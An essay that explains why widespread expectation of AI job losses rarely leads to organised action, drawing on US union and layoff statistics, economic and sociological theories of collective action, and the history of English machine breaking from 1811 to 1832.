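# Why worry about AI job loss rarely becomes organised action

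## The gap between worry and action

Many people expect artificial intelligence (AI) to eliminate jobs, but few of them have organised in response. Gallup's *Americans Cool Toward AI* (2026) reports that 79% of American adults expect AI to reduce the number of jobs in the United States over the next ten years, up from 73% in 2025. Employees negotiate over new machinery mainly through unions. According to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Union Members* (2026), 10.0% of American wage and salary workers, or 14.7 million people, belonged to a union in 2025.

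The comparison is rough because Gallup polled adults while the Bureau counts employees, and union membership is an imprecise measure of action on AI. It leaves out people who campaign through other groups and includes members whose unions have reason to welcome the technology. Mills Rodrigo (2026), in *Why Isn’t American Labor Leading the Fight Against AI?*, describes construction unions that oppose limits on data centres because building the centres keeps their members in work. Still, a large majority of adults expects job losses, and most employees don't belong to a union that could bargain over them.

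Technological displacement is the loss of a job, or of much of its work, because a machine or program now does it. Exposure measures how many of an occupation's tasks a technology could do, and a high score does not mean that anyone has lost a job. *Canaries in the Coal Mine?*, by the economists Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026), relies mainly on two measures of exposure. One uses the language model GPT-4 to rate how susceptible the tasks in a standard database of occupations are to automation. The other comes from the AI company Anthropic and tracks which tasks people bring to its model Claude, separating uses that replace a person's work from uses that assist it.

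An occupation exposed to AI can even grow. Suppose a program lets each bookkeeper handle twice as many clients. If the number of clients stays the same, firms need half as many bookkeepers. If lower prices double the number of clients, firms need as many bookkeepers as before, and if the number more than doubles, they need more.

### Ways of responding to a threatened job

A worker who expects a machine to take over their tasks can respond alone. They can retrain, move to an occupation that looks safer, save in case they become unemployed, or learn the new tool well enough to be kept on. They need no one else's agreement to do any of this, and they get most of the benefit themselves. These responses also leave the employer's plan largely unchanged. If ten clerks compete for four remaining posts, retraining affects which clerks stay but not how many.

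Collective action, in which people act together for a shared aim, can change the plan itself. Workers can bargain through a union over whether, how fast and on what terms a machine is introduced. They can also strike, so that a delay in settling costs the employer money. Some have sabotaged the machine. Outside the workplace, people can petition an authority, march, vote for a candidate who promises limits, or lobby legislators for a law. The effort and risk vary widely. Voting takes an hour and is secret, but strikers lose wages and sometimes their jobs, and saboteurs can go to prison. Bargaining requires little of each worker once a union exists, but someone has to build the union first.

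Researchers have to count attitudes, intentions and acts separately, because some people with the attitude never form the intention, and some with the intention never act. Gallup's 79% is an expectation about the whole country, which is not quite any of the three, and a person can hold it while thinking their own job is safe. An attitude would be worry or anger about the prospect. An intention is a statement about what someone would do, such as join a strike, and they can make it without giving anything up. An act usually leaves some trace, like a signed union card, a day without pay or a name on a petition. Someone may sincerely intend to join a union and never do it because their workplace has none. People can also become members without having set out to, as many did by taking a job where a union was already in place.

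The rival explanations for inaction differ on where people drop out between worry and action. People may expect AI to eliminate jobs, but not their own. They may misattribute losses caused by AI to trade, immigration or a bad economy, and direct their anger there. Some may think that nothing they do would work. Others may leave the effort to their colleagues and hope to share the gains, which economists call free riding. Many have no organisation to join. Inaction may also have been reasonable so far, because AI has not yet eliminated enough jobs to justify the trouble and risk of organising. Labour market figures for late 2026 give this last explanation some support.

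### Unions and who belongs to them

A union is an organisation of employees that negotiates with employers on their behalf. The resulting collective agreement sets pay, hours and other terms for all the workers it covers, including those who never joined the union. It can also contain clauses on new technology, such as a duty to give notice or to retrain people before dismissing them.

Union density is the share of employees who belong to a union. In the United States, the Bureau of Labor Statistics estimates it from a household survey that asks people whether they belong to a union or similar association in their current job and, if not, whether a union contract covers the job. In 2025, 1.8 million people were covered by a union contract without being members. Including them, 11.2% of employees had union representation. Density was 20.1% in 1983, the first year with comparable data. It peaked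 at nearly 35% in 1945, according to Equitable Growth's *Research shows unions dampen support for right-wing populism*.

Union membership varies widely across other rich countries. In the first half of the 2020s, roughly a fifth of employees in Britain belonged to a union, and about two thirds in Sweden. In France around a tenth did, close to the American figure, yet collective agreements covered nearly all French employees because the government extends industry-wide contracts to firms that did not sign them. In the United States, an agreement seldom reaches beyond the workplaces that have organised, so low membership leaves American workers much more exposed than French workers to decisions their employer makes alone.

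Density also varies a great deal inside the United States, as the Bureau of Labor Statistics' figures for 2025 show.

| Group of US employees | Union density, 2025 |
|---|---|
| Finance (private sector) | 0.8% |
| Insurance (private sector) | 1.2% |
| Professional and technical services (private sector) | 1.3% |
| Sales jobs | 2.5% |
| Computer and mathematical jobs | 3.7% |
| Office and administrative support jobs | 8.7% |
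| All employees | 10.0% |
| Construction and extraction jobs | 16.4% |
| Education, training and library jobs | 32.5% |

Software, finance and business services, where companies have adopted AI fastest, are among the least unionised industries in the table. Exposure to AI did not cause this, since union density was low in these industries long before chatbots were available, and it is also low in food service and farming. Still, it means AI has arrived first in industries where workers have few means of responding collectively.

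Several things keep white-collar union density low. In the private sector, American unions were historically strongest in manufacturing. Today they are strongest in government, where density is 32.9%, compared with 5.9% in private firms. Software companies had almost no union tradition, and an opinion essay in The New Republic dates the first certified union at a major American technology company to 2022, at the games maker Activision Blizzard. Under American labour law, according to Equitable Growth, workers organise and bargain one worksite at a time, so organising a company with many offices can take many separate campaigns. Right-to-work laws in many states let workers covered by a union contract decline to pay for it. Employers also classify some workers as independent contractors, sometimes wrongly, which leaves them without union rights.

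Pay matters too. Across all full-time workers, the median union member earned $1,404 a week in 2025 and the median nonunion worker $1,174. In computer and mathematical jobs, union members earned less, with a median of $1,665 compared with $2,045 for nonunion workers. The Bureau does not adjust these medians for employer, region or experience, so they do not show that joining a union lowers a programmer's pay. But a programmer who compares union and nonunion pay will not see the obvious advantage that a firefighter or an electrician sees.

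The New Republic essay puts more weight on identity, arguing that knowledge workers are among the least inclined to think of themselves as labour. It offers no data for this, and teachers don't fit the claim well. They are graduates who do knowledge work, yet nearly a third of people in education jobs belong to a union. Many of them work for local governments, which suggests that the employer and the law matter at least as much as how professionals see themselves.

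### Jobs lost to AI by late 2026

US unemployment was 4.0% in November 2026, which is low by historical standards. But Rainey (2026), in *US Economy Lost Jobs in November, Unemployment Rate Dropped to 4%*, notes that the rate fell as people left the labour force. The labour force shrank by about 178,000 in the month, and payrolls fell by 6,000. One economist saw an economy at or near full employment, but another, Heather Long of Navy Federal Credit Union, called it "low hire, low fire", meaning that employers are dismissing few people and hiring few.

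The most direct counts of AI layoffs come from Challenger, Gray & Christmas, a firm that helps dismissed workers find new jobs and tallies the cuts employers announce. Its latest figures are in Human Resources Director's *AI job cuts near 21,000, the highest monthly total since May* (2026). Employers named AI as a reason for 20,992 cuts in November, 28% of that month's total. In the first eleven months of 2026, they named it for 142,393 cuts, about 21% of the total and 160% more than in the same months of 2025. That is about one job for every thousand American employees. Announced cuts of all kinds fell 41% over the same period, to 692,510 (Blumenfeld, 2026, *Challenger Report*).

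These totals can be too high or too low. Challenger records employers' stated reasons without verifying them, and some announced cuts never happen. A company that overhired during the pandemic may prefer to cite AI. The monthly figures also swing widely, from 38,579 in May to 1,265 in October and nearly 21,000 in November, which looks more like the timing of a few large announcements than the steady spread of a technology. But such counts leave out hiring freezes, posts that are never advertised and teams that shrink as people leave, as Lichtenberg (2026) points out in *Goldman crunches the layoff math*. Goldman Sachs economists found 208,000 layoffs that companies attributed to AI between May 2023 and October 2026, a figure that excludes all of these. As of June, Goldman's model put the net drag from AI at about 11,000 jobs a month in the affected industries.

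Broader data suggest that AI has had a small effect on jobs overall. *What is really happening to jobs?*, a 2026 Stanford Institute for Economic Policy Research review by Neale Mahoney and two colleagues, compared unemployment across occupations by their exposure to AI. Since 2022 the rate had risen 0.77 percentage points in the most exposed fifth of occupations and 0.85 points in the least exposed fifth. If AI were putting large numbers of people out of work, unemployment should have risen more in the most exposed occupations. Only 5% of firms told the Census Bureau that AI had affected their employment, and as many of those reported gains as losses.

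The studies conflict on young workers. Brynjolfsson and colleagues used records from the payroll company ADP covering between 3.5 and 5 million employees a month, at firms they could follow from January 2021 to June 2026. They sorted occupations into fifths by exposure to AI and tracked employment by age. Among people aged 22 to 25, employment in the two most exposed fifths fell about 11% between November 2022, when ChatGPT was released, and June 2026. In the other three fifths it grew about 10%. The study's headline result is that young people's employment in exposed jobs was 19% lower than if it had kept pace with employment in the less exposed ones (0.89 / 1.10 = 0.81). Older workers in the same occupations showed no comparable gap.

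Brynjolfsson and colleagues describe this pattern but do not claim that AI caused it. The gap narrows when they control for education, some of the divergence predates ChatGPT, and national surveys show a weaker version of the pattern. The SIEPR review lists other possible causes. The Federal Reserve began raising interest rates sharply in March 2022, months before ChatGPT appeared, and two papers found that hiring in exposed occupations began to fall between the two events. Remote work may also have made employers less keen to hire beginners, who learn more slowly away from colleagues. When Brynjolfsson and colleagues added controls for such factors, the decline among young workers became notable only in 2024.

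Interest rates may well explain the early part of the gap. They explain less well why it kept widening through mid-2026, long after rates had peaked, or why it is concentrated in jobs where people use AI to replace tasks rather than assist with them. AI probably explains some of the later shortfall, though nobody has yet established how much.

How jobs are lost matters for collective action as much as how many are lost. Brynjolfsson and colleagues trace the young workers' gap mainly to reduced hiring, and little of it to people leaving or losing jobs. When someone is dismissed, workmates notice, a union can file a grievance, and a reporter can call the company. But no individual can know that a job would have been theirs if the employer had decided to recruit. A graduate who sends out eighty applications and hears nothing may blame the economy, the university or themselves. Existing staff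 still have their jobs, while the people who missed out have never met and share no workplace in which to organise. Only 4.7% of employed Americans aged 16 to 24 are union members, the lowest share of any age group, and an applicant without a job has no employer to bargain with.

### Kinds of evidence

Evidence on why people do or do not act comes in several forms. Theories of collective action suggest reasons why people with a shared grievance might each find it sensible not to act, but they cannot show how often those reasons apply. The history of machine breaking in England shows what workers who took action gained and suffered, though much of the record comes from magistrates and courts hostile to them. Union agreements, both on twentieth-century mechanisation and on AI since 2023, record the exact terms organised workers obtained, but those terms may go unenforced, and the agreements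 reveal little about people without a union.

Surveys reach those people, and they measure worry well and stated intentions passably. When researchers interview the same people before and after a job loss, they can see whether the loss changed their answers. In survey experiments, researchers show different information to randomly chosen groups, so they can attribute differences in answers to the information, but the outcome is usually still a survey answer. Studies of elections measure a real act on a large scale, but they often compare districts, and a district's results do not show which residents had lost work. Counts of strikes and protests cover the most demanding acts, but they depend on what journalists and organisers record, and protesters may have several reasons for turning out.

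## Theories of why people with a shared grievance do not organise

In *The Logic of Collective Action* (1965), the economist Mancur Olson argued that people with a common interest will not necessarily work together to further it, even if they are all rational and self-interested and agree on what they want. For example, every clerk in a firm might gain from a limit on automation, yet the clerks might not campaign for one. Until the 1960s, many economists, sociologists and political scientists had assumed that people in this position would normally act together.

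### Olson's argument

A rule that protects jobs is a public good in Olson's sense, because if one of the workers it covers enjoys it, nobody can feasibly withhold it from the rest. Workers who spent months campaigning get the same protection as workers who stayed at home. In a large group, one person's effort also makes almost no difference to whether the campaign succeeds. Helping takes time and money but barely changes the result a member can expect, so a self-interested member stays out. Because everyone else faces the same choice, the group fails to get something that all its members want.

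Suppose 10,000 workers would each gain $5,000 from a job-protection rule, and campaigning for it costs each participant $200 in dues and lost pay. Each participant raises the chance of winning by 0.01 percentage points, so the campaign is certain to win if everyone joins. One more participant therefore adds $0.50 (0.0001 × $5,000) to every worker's expected gain, or $5,000 across the group, which is 25 times the $200 cost. But a worker who considers only their own gain compares that $200 with $0.50, and is $199.50 better off staying away, however many others join. If all 10,000 reason like this, nobody takes part, and each worker misses the $4,800 net gain they would have had if everyone had joined.

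Olson's remedy for large groups is the selective incentive, a benefit or penalty that depends on whether a person takes part. In this example it has to be worth more than $199.50. Members-only legal help worth $250 to each worker would be enough, as would the disapproval of workmates if a worker would pay $250 to avoid it. Olson concluded that most unions cannot survive without some form of compulsory membership, which makes right-to-work laws very important in his theory. By the same reasoning, union membership is low in France because collective agreements cover nearly all workers, whether or not they join. Membership is much higher in Sweden, where unions run most of the unemployment insurance funds, which gives workers a private reason to join.

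Small groups can manage without such incentives. If a team has ten members and each raises the chance of winning by ten percentage points, taking part is worth $500 to each member and costs $200. On the same assumptions, joining pays in any group of fewer than 25. Olson adds that members of a small group notice who is helping and can respond, and that sometimes one member gains enough to pay for the whole effort alone. Neither happens in what he calls a latent group, which is so large that nobody notices one absence.

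Large groups also need more money and effort to organise before they win anything. Someone must find the members, get them to agree on how to share the burden, and pay staff. A group that has already organised for another purpose has done this work. A union formed to bargain over pay can therefore take up AI with fairly little extra effort, while workers without a union have to start from nothing.

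Olson considered the objection that a rational member would keep contributing for fear that leaving would prompt others to leave too. He rejected it for large groups because the loss of one person's dues does not noticeably raise the burden on anyone else, so nobody has a reason to leave in response.

### Why people join strikes and marches anyway

People do take part in collective action, which is the obvious objection to Olson's argument. Workers have struck without a union's backing, and strangers march together for causes whose outcome no single marcher can affect. The political economist Elinor Ostrom records that Olson's argument became known as the "zero contribution thesis", and its prediction in the example above is that none of the 10,000 workers will join.

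Olson answered the claim that people act from conviction with the example of the state. Governments can draw on patriotism, a shared culture and the obvious need for law and order, yet no major modern state has funded itself through voluntary contributions. This is good evidence that people seldom fund a large, permanent organisation out of conviction, but weaker evidence about whether they will join a march, which takes only an afternoon.

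Selective incentives, which reward people who take part or penalise those who do not, explain some of the collective action that does occur. Strikers may receive strike pay, for example, and workmates may shun anyone who crosses the picket line. But if the satisfaction of having done the right thing also counts as a selective incentive, no observation could contradict the theory, because anyone who takes part can be said to have received one.

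The economist Albert Hirschman (1980) offers a different reply in *Exit, Voice, and Loyalty*, a follow-up to a 1970 book of the same name. He accepts that much apparent apathy is free riding by people who care a good deal about an issue and expect someone else to deal with it. But he argues that taking part can become a benefit instead of a burden. His example is the wave of protest in the United States in 1970, after the invasion of Cambodia and the shooting of students at Kent State University. For many people, he writes, working for a policy is "the next best thing to having that policy", because they can be sure of having joined in even if they can't be sure of winning. Someone who finds a march worth $200 in itself will hardly care that their presence adds only $0.50 to the expected result.

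Hirschman's argument explains better than Olson's why many protests start suddenly, since the burdens of taking part and the public benefits rarely change overnight. It is much less useful for prediction because Hirschman does not specify which events will make people want to take part. The absence of a large movement against AI could therefore mean that the right event has not happened yet or that it never will.

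### Thresholds

Olson's calculation also leaves out how the risk of acting changes as others join. An employer can easily dismiss one worker who walks out but would struggle to dismiss five hundred. *Threshold Models of Collective Behavior*, by the sociologist Mark Granovetter (1978), includes this in a simple model. Each person has a threshold, which is the number or share of others who must act before that person will. At that point, the benefits of joining, as the person sees them, begin to outweigh the drawbacks.

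Granovetter imagines 100 people in a square where a riot might start. Each person has a threshold, which is the number of others who must be rioting before they join, and there is one person at each threshold from 0 to 99. The person with threshold 0 breaks a window, which brings in the person with threshold 1. Those two bring in the person with threshold 2, and so on until all 100 have joined. If someone with threshold 2 replaces the person with threshold 1, the first person still breaks the window but nobody joins, even though the average threshold has risen only from 49.50 to 49.51.

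Let F(x) be the share of people with a threshold of x or lower, and r(t) the share who have joined by step t. By the next step, everyone with a threshold at or below r(t) has joined, so r(t + 1) = F(r(t)). The process stops when a step adds nobody new, which happens when F(r) = r.

Granovetter shows that the result also holds for bell-shaped distributions of thresholds with an average of 25. When thresholds cluster tightly around the average, hardly anyone riots. As the standard deviation, a measure of their spread, increases to about 12.2, the number of rioters rises gradually to about six. Past that point, it jumps to nearly 100. The outcome also depends on who happens to be in the crowd. If crowds of 100 form at random from a city whose residents have evenly spread thresholds, about half will produce one rioter or none.

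Two offices of equally angry programmers could therefore behave differently, with one organising and the other staying quiet. Friendships can also affect who joins. Granovetter describes someone with a threshold of 50% in a crowd where 48 of 100 people have joined. That person would stay out if they gave everyone equal weight. But if they know 20 people in the crowd, 15 of whom have joined, and give each friend twice the weight of a stranger, they act as if 63 of 120 had joined, or 52.5%, and they join too.

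Granovetter lists strikes among the model's uses, and expects teachers without tenure to have higher thresholds than those with it. If the model is right, unions help partly because a strike ballot lets workers find out, before any of them loses a day's pay, how many colleagues would stop work. Employees who work from home and have no union may never learn that half their department would have joined them. The model's main weakness is that researchers can rarely measure thresholds in advance. Granovetter takes them as given, so he can explain how similar groups diverge but not why one person joins after ten others and another only after ninety.

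### Leaving or speaking up

A worker who dislikes what is happening can also go elsewhere. Hirschman calls leaving "exit" and staying to press for change "voice". In his original account, exit was usually easy, while voice took time, effort and sometimes money. Shareholders are his clearest case. Wall Street traditionally advised them to sell if they disliked the management, and most did. Voice became more common around 1970, when universities and other large investors began to object to companies' conduct on pollution and racial discrimination. Hirschman took this as a sign that people use voice more readily when they see a public interest at stake. For example, customers who dislike the taste of a food switch brands, but they complain if it is a health hazard.

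Exit helps the employee who leaves but does little for those who stay. It can also weaken a campaign, because the people most able to find other work often have the skills and confidence to be good organisers, and they may be the first to go.

The more widely employers adopt AI, the harder exit becomes. A translator can escape one agency's new software by moving to another agency, but not if every agency has bought it. Leaving the occupation may mean years of retraining and lower pay, and Hirschman later conceded that he had too readily assumed exit was easy. Harder exit should make voice relatively more attractive, but it does not make voice easy, and a worker can lack both options.

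### Not knowing who will lose

Unlike Olson's clerks, workers who face a new technology often do not know what they would gain. In *Resistance to Reform* (1991), the economists Raquel Fernandez and Dani Rodrik showed that this uncertainty can change how a majority votes. They wrote mainly about trade policy, but their argument applies to any change whose winners and losers nobody can fully identify beforehand.

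Their first example, scaled up to 100 voters and put in dollars, is a reform that would give 60 people $3,000 each and cost the other 40 $3,000 each. Forty of the winners already work in the industry that will grow, and they know they will gain. The other 60 voters work in the industry that will shrink. Twenty of them will move and gain, and 40 will lose, but none can tell which group they will be in. Each therefore expects (20 × $3,000 − 40 × $3,000) / 60 = −$1,000 and votes no. The reform fails by 60 votes to 40, although 60 people would have gained from it.

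Uncertainty can also work the other way. Suppose ten voters know they will gain $4,500. Another 90 do not know whether they will be among the 20 who gain $4,500 or the 70 who lose $1,000. Each of the 90 expects to gain about $222, so everyone votes yes, and 70 people end up worse off. Those 70 now know they lost, and they can repeal the reform at the next vote. When voters reject a reform, they learn nothing about who would have gained, so they have no reason to change their minds. Fernandez and Rodrik conclude that uncertainty favours the status quo. In Antonio Ciccone's 2004 comment, also titled *Resistance to Reform*, the bias is weaker because some people move into the activities a reform favours and then vote to keep it.

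This bias predicts either resistance to AI or passivity, depending on which change needs the workers' support. If a union contract requires their consent before the employer installs a system, workers who don't know whether they will benefit may refuse, even if most of them would have gained. In most American workplaces, however, the employer needs no such consent, and the change that needs support is a new rule restricting the technology. Workers may be just as unsure about that rule, since it might save one employee's job but deprive another of a promotion that the new tool would have brought. The bias then works against the restriction, and workers remain passive.

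Passivity seems the more likely outcome in the United States because so few employees there have a union. This prediction is rough because it depends on how people rate their own chances, which changes as employers adopt the technology and workers see who has lost. A majority could turn against AI at that stage, as in the second example, but many of the losers may have left the firm by then. The model also deals with votes, which take far less effort than organising a campaign.

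### Organisation or disruption

Much earlier work on social movements treated worsening grievances as the main cause of protest. The sociologists John McCarthy and Mayer Zald doubted this in *Resource Mobilization and Social Movements* (1977), citing several studies that found little or no link between deprivation and people's willingness to take part. They were willing to assume that any society has enough discontent to support a movement, and that whether one forms depends on whether someone can gather the money and labour to run it. They started from Olson's problem and asked who provides that money and labour.

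McCarthy and Zald found that outsiders often pay to organise people with a shared grievance. Older Americans needed help with medical bills long before Medicare, the public health insurance programme for the elderly. But the groups that lobbied for it formed only after a bill was already before Congress and the American Medical Association had remarked that the elderly were not complaining. A lobbying group set up by the AFL-CIO, a trade union federation, organised these groups. McCarthy and Zald also expected movements to form more readily among people who already belong to the same associations or communities. Applied to AI, their approach predicts action where organisations exist, even if the most worried people work elsewhere.

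In *Poor People's Movements*, Piven and Cloward (1979) drew nearly the opposite lesson from four American movements, those of the unemployed and industrial workers in the 1930s and the later civil rights and welfare rights movements. They argue that mass defiance forced concessions from industry and government, through strikes in the 1930s and civil disobedience in the 1960s. In their view, formal membership organisations tended to blunt that defiance because their leaders became entrenched and grew close to the authorities, and most of these organisations collapsed as the protests faded. Leaders who might have escalated a protest were "preoccupied with trying to build and sustain embryonic formal organizations", according to a passage quoted in The New York Review of Books.

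Piven and Cloward did not oppose coordination, and they admit that the industrial unions are a partial exception. They attribute those unions' survival and ability to protect their members to the members' position in mass production. Critics also disputed the history. *Disruption, Organization, and Reform*, an essay in the magazine Dissent, argues that support from third parties mattered more than how serious a protest was. It notes that Piven and Cloward's discussion of protest omits many of the cities that paid the most relief, such as Rochester and Buffalo. Jenkins (1983), reviewing the dispute in *Resource Mobilization Theory*, agreed with Piven and Cloward that disruption leads to success and that people can disrupt without a formal organisation. He thought them wrong to claim that formal organisation is necessarily incompatible with mobilisation.

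Jenkins's position seems right, and it implies that many people exposed to AI are badly placed to organise, because few of them have a union and some could not cause much disruption if they tried. A strike works when the employer needs the strikers, so it loses force once a program can do their work.

### Six explanations and what each predicts

These theories offer four explanations for why worry about AI rarely leads to action: free riding, late or uncertain harm, weak organisation and people leaving for other work. Two more come from dropping assumptions that Olson made for the sake of argument.

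He showed that a group could fail to act even if its members agreed completely. Workers facing AI often disagree. An experienced lawyer may earn more with a tool that leaves a trainee with nothing to do, and construction workers gain from building data centres. The way unions divide up occupations can deepen these differences.

Workers also need politicians who will take up their grievance. Chaudoin and Mangini (2021), in *Why Populists Neglect Automation*, ask why politicians blame foreign competition for factory job losses when automation is at least as much to blame. By April 2020, Donald Trump had mentioned trade or tariffs in at least 528 tweets, and automation, robots or technology in 29. Chaudoin and Mangini argue that economic nationalists agree on limiting imports but are divided over limiting machines, because American technology makes the country more self-sufficient. In their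 survey experiment, Americans read a news story about layoffs at a car plant. When the cause was American automation, respondents put more weight on help such as unemployment benefits, relative to restrictions, than when the jobs had moved abroad. On this account, politicians find trade a better issue to campaign on even when voters understand why they lost their jobs.

| Explanation | What it predicts | What would count against it |
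|---|---|---|
| Free riding | More action in small groups, and where only participants get some benefit or avoid some penalty | Large groups act just as readily without such incentives |
| Late or uncertain harm | Little action until employers announce cuts, then more among the people affected | People who know AI will cost them their jobs stay as quiet as everyone else |
| Divided interests | More action where a whole workforce faces the same threat | Workforces under a common threat are no more active than divided ones |
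| Weak organisation | Action where unions or similar networks exist, whatever the level of worry | Equally worried workers act as often without a union as with one |
| Missing or misdirected political outlet | Anger aimed at trade or immigration, and support for limits on AI once a credible candidate offers them | Voters ignore such candidates when they appear |
| Exit to other work | Least action among people who can easily change jobs | People with nowhere to go are just as inactive |

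Some of these predictions overlap. For example, free riding and weak organisation both imply more action where unions exist. A better test is what happens when an organiser arrives at a workplace without a union. Workers should join and pay dues if they lacked only organisation, but if free riding is the obstacle, many will welcome the campaign and let their colleagues pay the dues.

Unlike the other five, late or uncertain harm may make inaction reasonable for the whole group. If each of the 10,000 workers had only a 2% chance of ever losing the $5,000 that the rule would protect, the rule would be worth an average of $100 to each of them, or $1 million in all. A campaign that everyone joined would cost $2 million, so the workers would be right not to organise. The campaign would be worth more than it cost only if the risk were above 4%. At 10%, for example, the rule would be worth $5 million,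 and the workers would all lose by staying out, as Olson described.

Employers attributed about one job cut per thousand American employees to AI in the first eleven months of 2026. Ten years at that pace would put the average employee's risk at roughly 1%, below the threshold in this example. But the pace had more than doubled in a year, and the risk is much higher in some jobs than in others. Workers who wait learn more about the threat, but their bargaining power may shrink as employers come to need them less. Waiting is therefore more reasonable if they could still act effectively once the harm was clear.

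## Machine breaking in England, 1811 to 1832

The best-known cases of workers organising against machines come from England between 1811 and 1832. Textile workers called Luddites broke knitting frames, shearing frames and looms, mostly in 1811 and 1812. Farm labourers broke threshing machines in the Swing riots, which began in 1830. Hardly any of these people could vote, and trade unions were illegal until 1824.

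The Luddites were named after Ned Ludd, supposedly an apprentice knitter who was told to "square his needles", or adjust his machine, and took this as an order to flatten it with a hammer. In *Engines of Mischief*, the historian Adrian Randall (2006) dates their raids to a deep slump. Britain was blockading ports Napoleon controlled, and in 1809 the United States retaliated by closing its ports to British ships. Exports fell, unemployment rose, and poor harvests in 1810 and 1811 made food expensive. But workers in many trades suffered in these years without breaking machines, so hardship alone does not explain the raids.

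### What each trade objected to

The framework knitters of Nottinghamshire and the neighbouring counties made stockings and lace on hand-operated frames. Merchants called hosiers gave out the work and paid by the piece. Most knitters rented their frames and owed the rent even in weeks without work. They complained of falling piece rates and the number of newcomers to the trade, but above all of "cut-ups", cheap stockings cut and sewn from flat cloth knitted on wide frames. Knitters had long accepted the wide frame for other goods, but cut-ups took less skill to make, so hosiers could give the work to women and apprentices with little training. In December 1811 the Nottingham Review reported that knitters broke wide frames "not for being upon any new construction" but because the goods made on them were shoddy and would ruin the trade.

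The croppers of Yorkshire had a simpler complaint, which was that two machines could replace their whole occupation. Croppers finished woollen cloth by raising its surface and trimming it with heavy hand shears, which took great skill and paid well. The gig mill raised the surface by machine, and the shearing frame trimmed it.

In Lancashire, cotton weavers who worked hand looms at home opposed steam looms and the machines that prepared yarn for them. In April 1812 a letter signed "General Justice" gave a Stockport manufacturer, Thomas Garside, seven days to remove his machines. The writers said they had not burned the factory because other masters, whom they did not want to harm, occupied parts of it. But steam looms were still rare in 1812, and low wages and high food prices probably mattered more to most weavers.

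### Petitions and appeals to the law

Before they broke machines, croppers in Yorkshire and the West Country pressed the courts and Parliament to enforce a sixteenth-century statute that banned gig mills. Parliament instead suspended the old woollen laws in 1803 and repealed them in 1809. The knitters also had a legal argument. They believed that the charter Charles II had granted their trade allowed only stockings knitted in one piece and provided for the destruction of frames that made fraudulent goods.

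The knitters kept lobbying while the raids went on. Luddite Bicentenary's *The Framework-knitters Bill is rejected by the House of Lords* (2012) describes how Gravenor Henson and a committee of knitters spent more than five months campaigning for a bill to regulate the trade. The Lords rejected it in a single afternoon on 24 July 1812. The Earl of Lauderdale objected that it interfered in bargains between manufacturers and their workmen. The knitters knew how to use lawful means, but Parliament no longer wanted to regulate wages or methods of production.

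### How the raids worked

Threatening letters often preceded raids. Randall points out that they were a normal stage of industrial disputes, since they let workers state their demands without anyone coming forward to negotiate. In March 1812 "Genaral Lud" wrote to the hosier George Rowbottom that nobody in Arnold, Bulwell, Hucknall or Basford would take work except at the full price, and added a drawing of a gallows. A Yorkshire letter threatened the owner of some shearing frames with a visit from 300 men. Such letters are poor evidence of how many people were involved. One threat sent to a Gloucestershire clothier in Ludd's name turned out to have been written by a 15-year-old employee.

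Early in 1811, knitters in the village of Arnold began by removing the wires from frames that made cut-ups, which stopped the frames without doing lasting damage. The hosiers concerned would not compromise. On 11 March knitters from the villages marched into Nottingham, where magistrates called out troops, and later that day a crowd at Arnold broke fifty frames. After that the raiders went from village to village in small, disguised groups.

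The Luddites also relied on their neighbours' silence. The authorities offered 50 guineas, about a year's wages for many workers, for evidence that led to a conviction. Yet the historian Eric Hobsbawm wrote in *The machine breakers* (1952) that nobody in Nottinghamshire denounced a single Luddite, though plenty of small masters must have known who broke their frames. In Yorkshire the secrecy eventually failed. After four men ambushed and killed the mill owner William Horsfall in 1812, one of them, Benjamin Walker, informed on the other three, who were hanged.

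### Troops, trials and what the Luddites won

In February 1812 the government proposed the death penalty for breaking frames. Hansard's *Frame Work Bill* records some opposition in the Commons, including from a member who had wanted to support the government but found it "altogether impossible" to vote for the bill. Lord Byron attacked the bill in the Lords, but it passed. According to UK Parliament's *The Frame Breaking Act*, the law covered lace frames as well as stocking frames. A further law, in force until March 1813, gave magistrates in the disturbed districts extra powers.

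The government deployed 12,000 troops, more than Wellington had taken to the Peninsula in 1808. At York in January 1813 it put more than 60 men on trial. About half went free, many for lack of evidence, but the authorities hanged 17, and organised raids in Yorkshire ended.

The knitters won a temporary concession. Two weeks after the first mass attack, the Nottingham hosiers met and recommended that the trade pay the old prices for properly made stockings. The agreement seems to have held through the summer of 1811, then broke down as business worsened. The croppers fared worse. Within a few years shearing frames were common across the West Riding, and most croppers were unemployed or on short time.

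Earlier raids in Wiltshire held off the machines for longer. The shearmen there, who did the same work as the croppers, attacked mills in 1802, and Hobsbawm concludes that they certainly delayed mechanisation. He cites an 1816 petition which says that Trowbridge had no gig mills or shearing frames during the war but was now gaining more every day. A delay of ten years or more would help a cropper of 50 much more than an apprentice.

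### What historians disagree about

Hobsbawm argued that many machine breakers destroyed machines to put pressure on employers, not out of blind desperation or hostility to machines as such. He called this "collective bargaining by riot". The tactic had a long record of success. In the 1740s, coalminers in Northumberland burned pit-head machinery and won a sizeable pay rise. West Country weavers broke into their masters' houses and cut cloth from the looms in 1726 and 1727, and ended up with something close to a collective agreement.

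Machine breaking suited the way people worked. In 1814 the town clerk of Nottingham reported a strike against J. and George Ray, a firm that mostly employed knitters who owned their frames. These knitters could hurt the firm just by stopping work. Most other hosiers owned the frames and rented them out, which gave them far more control over their knitters. The clerk thought breaking frames was perhaps the most effective way to coerce those hosiers.

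Machine breaking reduced the free-riding problem. A strike by poor people without a strike fund is weak because anyone who keeps working undermines it, but nobody can work on a broken frame, whether or not they support the campaign. A few dozen raiders could therefore stop production that would have taken hundreds of strikers to stop, although the raiders bore nearly all the danger.

Hobsbawm accepted that some workers opposed machines because they saved labour, but he thought this resistance surprisingly weak and quite selective. In Lancashire between 1778 and 1780, rioters spared spinning machines with up to 24 spindles, which fitted in a cottage, and destroyed the larger ones that only factories could use. Miners accepted new methods that did not affect the position of the man at the coalface.

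E. P. Thompson gave more weight to what the workers believed. In *The Making of the English Working Class* (1963), he set out to rescue the Luddite cropper and others from "the enormous condescension of posterity". He argued that the bitterest conflicts were often more about custom, justice, independence and security than about wages. He also thought that Luddism in the north came close to insurrection and overlapped with an underground political movement. Malcolm Thomis disputed this in *The Luddites* (1970), treating machine breaking mainly as a tactic in industrial disputes.

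There is little evidence that the Luddites had political motives, and the Victorian Web says there is none. Randall is less certain. He finds credible but sketchy reports that delegates from the East Midlands visited workers in Yorkshire and Lancashire in early 1812, and he notes that other people were plotting political change at the same time. The delegates may have been conspirators, or they may have been asking other trades for help, as workers in a dispute usually did. Secret groups leave few records, and paid informers had reason to exaggerate, so historians may never settle the question.

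Randall also qualifies Hobsbawm's claim that the East Midlands raids had nothing to do with new machinery. The frames were old, but the hosiers were using them in a new way that let less skilled people do the knitters' work. A modern employee might have a similar objection to software that lets a junior colleague do the same job for less.

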